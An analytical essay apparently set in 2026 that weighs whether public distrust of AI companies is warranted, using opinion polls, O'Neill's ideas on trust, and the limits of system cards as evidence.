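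If outsiders reward AI companies for publishing clear numbers, managers may pay for more multiple-choice tests and less open-ended exploration, even if the exploration finds more dangers. A multiple-choice test gives a score that is easy to report in a system card. An experienced tester, however, might spend a month talking to a model and come away worried by a pattern in its answers that she can't yet define. With less of this exploration, the company would learn less about its model, even though its system card would be easier to read.

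Nguyen accepts that public scrutiny can expose bias and corruption, and he weighs the damage to expertise against that benefit without concluding that experts should work in secret. The damage seems worth accepting where a company has strong reasons to mislead, as it may when a bad result would delay a profitable launch. Letting other experts examine the tester's notes and publish their opinion of her judgement can reduce the damage. The public would then have to trust those experts, but the tester wouldn't have to turn her concern into a score before anyone took it seriously.

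None of the experiments described here used a company's safety report, so we can only infer the likely effect of system cards on public trust from studies of reviews, mazes, apartments and skin photographs. People in those studies usually judged one answer at a time. Someone reading a system card has to judge a whole company, often has much longer to think, and may already have a strong opinion of the company.

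Researchers could test system cards by taking those of two older models, one of which later proved to have a serious fault that its developer could have found, and removing the names. Some readers would see a card, some would see a version with the same length and layout but no real information, and some would see only a short description of the model. All of them would then estimate how likely the model was to have a serious fault, and would be paid for accuracy. Older models are suitable because their faults have had time to come to light, so researchers could check the estimates against them. The test would need several such pairs, since readers might prefer the better model's card just because it was better written.

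## Judging whether present public distrust is warranted

Opinion polls are the main evidence of what the public thinks of real AI companies, and in the United States and Britain they mostly find distrust. Whether that distrust is warranted depends on what people don't trust the companies to do and what evidence they have for their distrust, but pollsters rarely ask about either.

### Four objects of distrust

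Polls about "trust in AI" cover at least four different things: AI systems, the companies behind them, the people who run those companies, and the governments that might regulate them. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and in the US government to regulate it effectively. In a poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted AI itself. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked whether people trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*.

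| Object | Poll | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | YouGov, 13–16 February 2026, US | 58 per cent trust AI not much or not at all |
| Companies | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 US adults | 59 per cent have not too much confidence or none |
| Leaders | CNBC and Generation Lab, summer 2026, 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 | From 65 per cent (Satya Nadella of Microsoft) to 81 per cent (Alex Karp of Palantir) |
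| Regulators | Pew Research Center, same poll | 67 per cent have not too much confidence or none in the US government |

The percentages are similar, but the polls differ in what they asked and who answered. Pew's question about companies covers any American firm that uses AI, so a respondent could have had her bank's chatbot in mind. The poll about leaders covered only young adults. In *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, Lahiri (2026) reports that poll's results without mentioning the age limit, and a reader could easily take them for the views of the whole public.

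Other widely reported polls measure worry, which is not the same as distrust. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found 52 per cent more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 American adults in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver about that poll, and he was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. That would happen only if the trucks worked, so he could hold this fear while fully trusting their makers' competence.

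About three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). But dislike is different from distrust, since somebody may dislike a company for using too much electricity and still believe what it publishes about its tests.

### What O'Neill objects to in polls

O'Neill objects that polls of this sort record attitudes to types of institution, whereas people who place trust well judge particular ones. A sensible parent who is asked whether she trusts teachers would want to know which teachers, and to do what. A poll doesn't let her make those distinctions, so she can only give a general impression.

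YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), put to Americans in November, asks about the leaders of all the major AI companies at once and names no task. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), put to Britons in September, asks whether AI companies can "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". The second question is much better because respondents know which failure to think about, but it still treats the companies as one and combines two tasks. A company might keep its own agents under control and be poor at stopping criminals from misusing them.

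Her other objection, that other people's trust is no evidence of trustworthiness, applies equally to distrust. The fact that 59 per cent of Americans doubt AI companies gives the other 41 per cent no reason to do the same, unless the doubters know something the others don't. Most respondents have seen much the same headlines, so their answers add little to those reports.

Polls can't settle whether AI companies deserve distrust, but they can help show whether distrust responds to evidence if pollsters repeat a question as circumstances change or ask about several companies. They are much less useful for judging whether distrust is well calibrated, because an answer such as "not too much confidence" gives no probability to compare with a company's record.

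### Whether opinion follows events

Pew asked its question about companies in August 2024 and again in February 2026, and 59 per cent expressed little or no confidence both times. Most of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 and the best-known resignations came to light from the summer onwards, so they can't have caused the distrust Pew measured in February.

Worry has also changed very little since 2023. Lahiri accurately describes a sharp rise in the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI, from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent, but in the intermediate polls that Pew lists, nearly all of the rise came in one short period. The share was 38 per cent in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and 52 per cent by the following summer. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, while the models have changed enormously.

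Two polls from 2026 are too different to show whether Americans' concern about the pace of AI changed between February and September. Pew found in February that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. These similar figures do not establish that several months of alarming news left opinion unchanged, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three substantive answers add up to 99 per cent. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly, and compared with that, September's figure would be a fall.

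Even a stable poll result is hard to interpret, because individuals can change their minds while the totals stay the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same Americans in early 2026 and again that summer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to affect the country badly fell only from 42 to 39 per cent. Yet the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept their relative positions exactly. Presumably some people changed their minds, and others answered a vague question differently on different days.

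People who already distrust a company may also have little room to lower their trust further. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is trustworthy, then hears of an incident three times as likely at an untrustworthy company as at a trustworthy one. Her estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. If it does, she has responded correctly to the evidence, but she would probably tell a pollster both before and after that she trusts the company "not too much".

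### Whether people tell the companies apart

Britons distinguish between industries. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. The Generation Lab poll is one of the few that can be used to check whether people also distinguish between AI companies.

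The next table compares six leaders' ratings with two figures for their companies. The first is the company's score in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, which roughly measures how much evidence the company had published by the end of 2024 that it was keeping them. The second is the share of American adults who told Pew in February 2026 that they used the company's chatbot, a rough measure of familiarity.

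| Leader and company | Young adults who trust the leader | White House score | Adults who use its chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35 per cent | 73.3 | 17 per cent |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31 per cent | 83.3 | 44 per cent |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 30 per cent | Did not sign | 8 per cent |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29 per cent | 66.7 | 14 per cent |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26 per cent | 76.7 | 24 per cent |
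| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24 per cent | 80.0 | 6 per cent |

Among the five companies with a score, trust is only weakly related to published evidence, with a rank correlation of −0.2. The rank correlation between trust and chatbot use is 0.5, which fits the idea that people trust what they know. Five companies are too few to establish either relationship, and the measures are crude. Chatbot use, for example, doesn't capture that nearly everybody knows Google and Microsoft from older products, or that Musk is famous for cars, rockets and politics. Still, young adults rated Musk above Amodei, which is hard to explain if they were judging by how openly the two men's companies report risks, since xAI disclosed nothing about its models' risks when researchers scored it in 2025.

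Many respondents probably had no view of these people, and a poll that counts such respondents as distrustful exaggerates how much distrust there is. The percentages who trusted and distrusted Nadella add up to 100, as do Karp's, which suggests that the published results had no "don't know" category. A January 2026 poll for a campaign group, Tech Oversight (2026), did allow that answer when it asked for opinions of Sam Altman, and 44 per cent chose it. Altman looks very unpopular if those people are included (26 per cent favourable), but only slightly unpopular if they are left out (47 per cent of the remaining 1,000).

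Party loyalty also seems to affect the ratings. In its annual reputation poll with Harris, Axios (2026) quoted the pollster's chief executive as saying that all the AI firms it covers, except Anthropic, had shifted to the right. Republicans and Democrats who observe the same conduct may reasonably weigh it differently if one group cares more about innovation and the other about workers. In that case, the ratings measure approval of a company's aims more than belief in its honesty.

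Confidence in the regulator has also changed with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have switched positions since the earlier poll. This change is easier to defend because the government changed between the polls, and a voter who trusted one administration to write AI rules need not trust the next.

### The case that the distrust is warranted

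People can have a sound reason to doubt all AI developers without knowing how the companies differ. Every leading developer earns more if the public believes its products are safe, and each decides much of what the public sees. Outsiders can directly verify only a small share of the companies' claims, and companies have withdrawn promises and released reports late often enough to give this worry a factual basis. For a high-stakes task, such as keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, even 90 per cent confidence in a company would be too little.

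Some members of the public reason in this way. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was going to let these companies do whatever they want. She cited no incidents, but she was objecting to the absence of constraints, and a company with a strong profit motive is riskier to trust when it is unsupervised. If effective rules arrived, her reason would disappear, and her distrust ought to weaken. Many Americans also want more rules. Annenberg found in the summer of 2026 that 68 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58 per cent of Republicans.

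The public also seems to distinguish between the areas AI might affect. In Annenberg's two surveys, 57 per cent expected AI to help medical research and 16 per cent expected it to do harm there, while 6 per cent expected it to help privacy and data security and 69 per cent expected harm. Those questions were about AI rather than the companies developing it, but people who rejected AI altogether would not answer this way. Science fiction does not dominate people's idea of AI either. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or something from science fiction.

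All this supports distrust of the industry's ability to supervise itself, but it gives much less support to the view that AI companies lie about everything or are all equally bad.

### The case that it is partly misplaced

Much of the distrust of AI developers may come from a broader distrust of institutions. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net trust in several kinds of institution to use AI responsibly, meaning the percentage who trust them minus the percentage who don't. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, social media companies −23 and the federal government −28. Because all four scores are negative, the score for AI companies is weak evidence of a problem particular to them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans also trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

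Distrust of social media companies can sometimes reasonably extend to AI developers. Meta runs social networks and also trains AI models, under the same chief executive, so its conduct in one business is decent evidence about the other. Anthropic has never run a social network, so anger about what social networks did to teenagers is poor evidence about whether Anthropic reports its test results honestly. That anger would be somewhat relevant if the harm was caused by something the companies share, such as pressure from investors to grow.

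The spread of distrust from governments to companies is also partly sensible, because Americans who think nobody competent is supervising AI developers have one less reason to trust them, whatever the developers are like.

Differences between countries are harder to explain by developers' conduct. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31 per cent of people in the United States trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 81 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent on average. Those figures may well reflect real differences between governments. But in a 2025 international survey by Pew Research Center, only 16 per cent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, compared with about half of Americans. Many of the leading models come from the same few American companies wherever people use them. If concern varies threefold while the companies stay largely the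 same, most of the variation must come from something else, such as local rules, local news or hopes for the economy.

Public distrust of AI companies is hard to explain as simply inherited from "big tech", because surveys find different levels of trust in the two. The World Economic Forum (2024) published survey figures showing that global trust in AI companies had fallen from 62 to 54 per cent in five years, and that people trusted them less than technology companies in general. In Morning Consult's American figures, people trusted AI companies more. The questions, countries and years all differ, so neither result disproves the other.

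Some people in the industry blame public distrust on the industry's own warnings. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it* argues that leading companies have exaggerated AI's dangers to make their technology look powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons, and that this has seriously damaged trust. If the warnings were exaggerated, the resulting fear is misplaced. But if they were sincere and roughly right, people who became more wary after hearing them responded properly to evidence, and the harm to worry about is the danger itself rather than the loss of trust. Polls can't be used to settle which is true, because worry jumped in early 2023, when millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time and talk of extinction was first reaching the newspapers.

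### Why people use what they distrust

O'Neill noticed that people who say they distrust a profession often go on relying on it, and AI is a clear case. In the *Economist* poll by YouGov, 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent had little or no trust in it. These figures total 121 per cent, so at least 21 per cent of Americans must be in both groups. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week despite their worries about privacy and trust.

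Heavy users of AI are about as worried about privacy as non-users. Annenberg counted people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month. Of these, 69 per cent expected AI to harm privacy and data security, compared with 68 per cent of people who had not used it that month. But 44 per cent of heavy users expected AI to benefit education, compared with 14 per cent of non-users. A plausible explanation is that users can see whether a chatbot explains algebra well, but can't see what happens to their conversations. People who were already hopeful about AI in education may also have been more likely to start using it.

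Stewart, the teacher who wants the companies regulated, regularly uses AI to create assignments. This is consistent with distrusting the companies to do other things, such as protect children. She can read an assignment before she hands it out, so she risks wasting a few minutes and could save an hour. Other people have less choice about using AI, for instance because a search engine now puts an AI summary above its results.

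Giving up the product would also do very little to protect someone from the most serious dangers. If a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist, the victims will include people who have never used a chatbot. One customer's departure won't change the developer's decision, so a person who thinks the company is reckless has a good reason to vote for stricter rules but hardly any reason to stop using the product. Frequent users appear to reason this way. In an August 2026 survey, Just Capital (2026) found that 78 per cent of Americans who used AI a few times a week supported a pause in its development.

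### What undertrust costs

Polling of non-users gives some idea of the benefits that people forgo. In Pew's February poll, 51 per cent of American adults did not use chatbots. Of these, 54 per cent named concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45 per cent named doubts about accuracy. But 60 per cent named lack of interest as a major reason, so many would stay away from even a perfectly trustworthy product. Those who fear for their data may also be right. Undertrust harms people who would have gained from a product and whose fears about it were false, and pollsters cannot count them without knowing how each company treats data.

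Undertrust can also lead people to ignore true warnings, though this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and most of the public, despite distrusting them, also thought that AI was moving too fast. But people may have reached that view on their own, and they wouldn't already believe a warning about something less familiar, such as a flaw in how companies test their models. Checking is also hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 per cent of Americans found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

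The least visible harm of distrusting all companies equally is that the more trustworthy ones get no reward. Suppose two companies share ten million customers equally, each customer brings in $100 of profit a year, and one company spends $50 million a year more than its rival on safety (all figures invented). If customers distrust both equally, the careful company earns $50 million less and has a lasting reason to cut its safety spending. It would recover the $50 million if it attracted 500,000 of its rival's customers, or 5 per cent of the market. A small group of well-informed customers could therefore cover the extra spending, even if everyone else still distrusted both companies.

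Raising trust in both companies by the same amount would not move any customers from one to the other. This is one reason to agree with Busuioc and Maggetti (2026), who argue against maximising trust. Similarly, in the earlier example of four companies, the public that could rank them did better, although it trusted them less on average.

Company leaders tend to describe the problem as a shortage of trust. According to a TechCrunch article reposted in Expat Indo's *AI Crisis of Trust*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the negative public view of AI fundamentally a "crisis of trust" in August 2026 and said that people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry. Polls support him on all three. If this distrust is mistaken, companies need to supply better evidence; otherwise, they need to behave better.

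Fifty-five per cent of Just Capital's respondents said that a pause in development would increase their trust in AI models, and daily users were more likely than others to say that it would increase their trust in the companies a lot. Such predictions are a weak guide to how people would actually feel. It also matters who orders the pause. People might sensibly feel safer if a law stopped every developer at once, but they couldn't learn from it which companies deserved trust, because careful and careless ones would all have to stop. A company that paused alone, while its rivals carried on and took its customers, would give the public much better evidence of whether it deserved trust.
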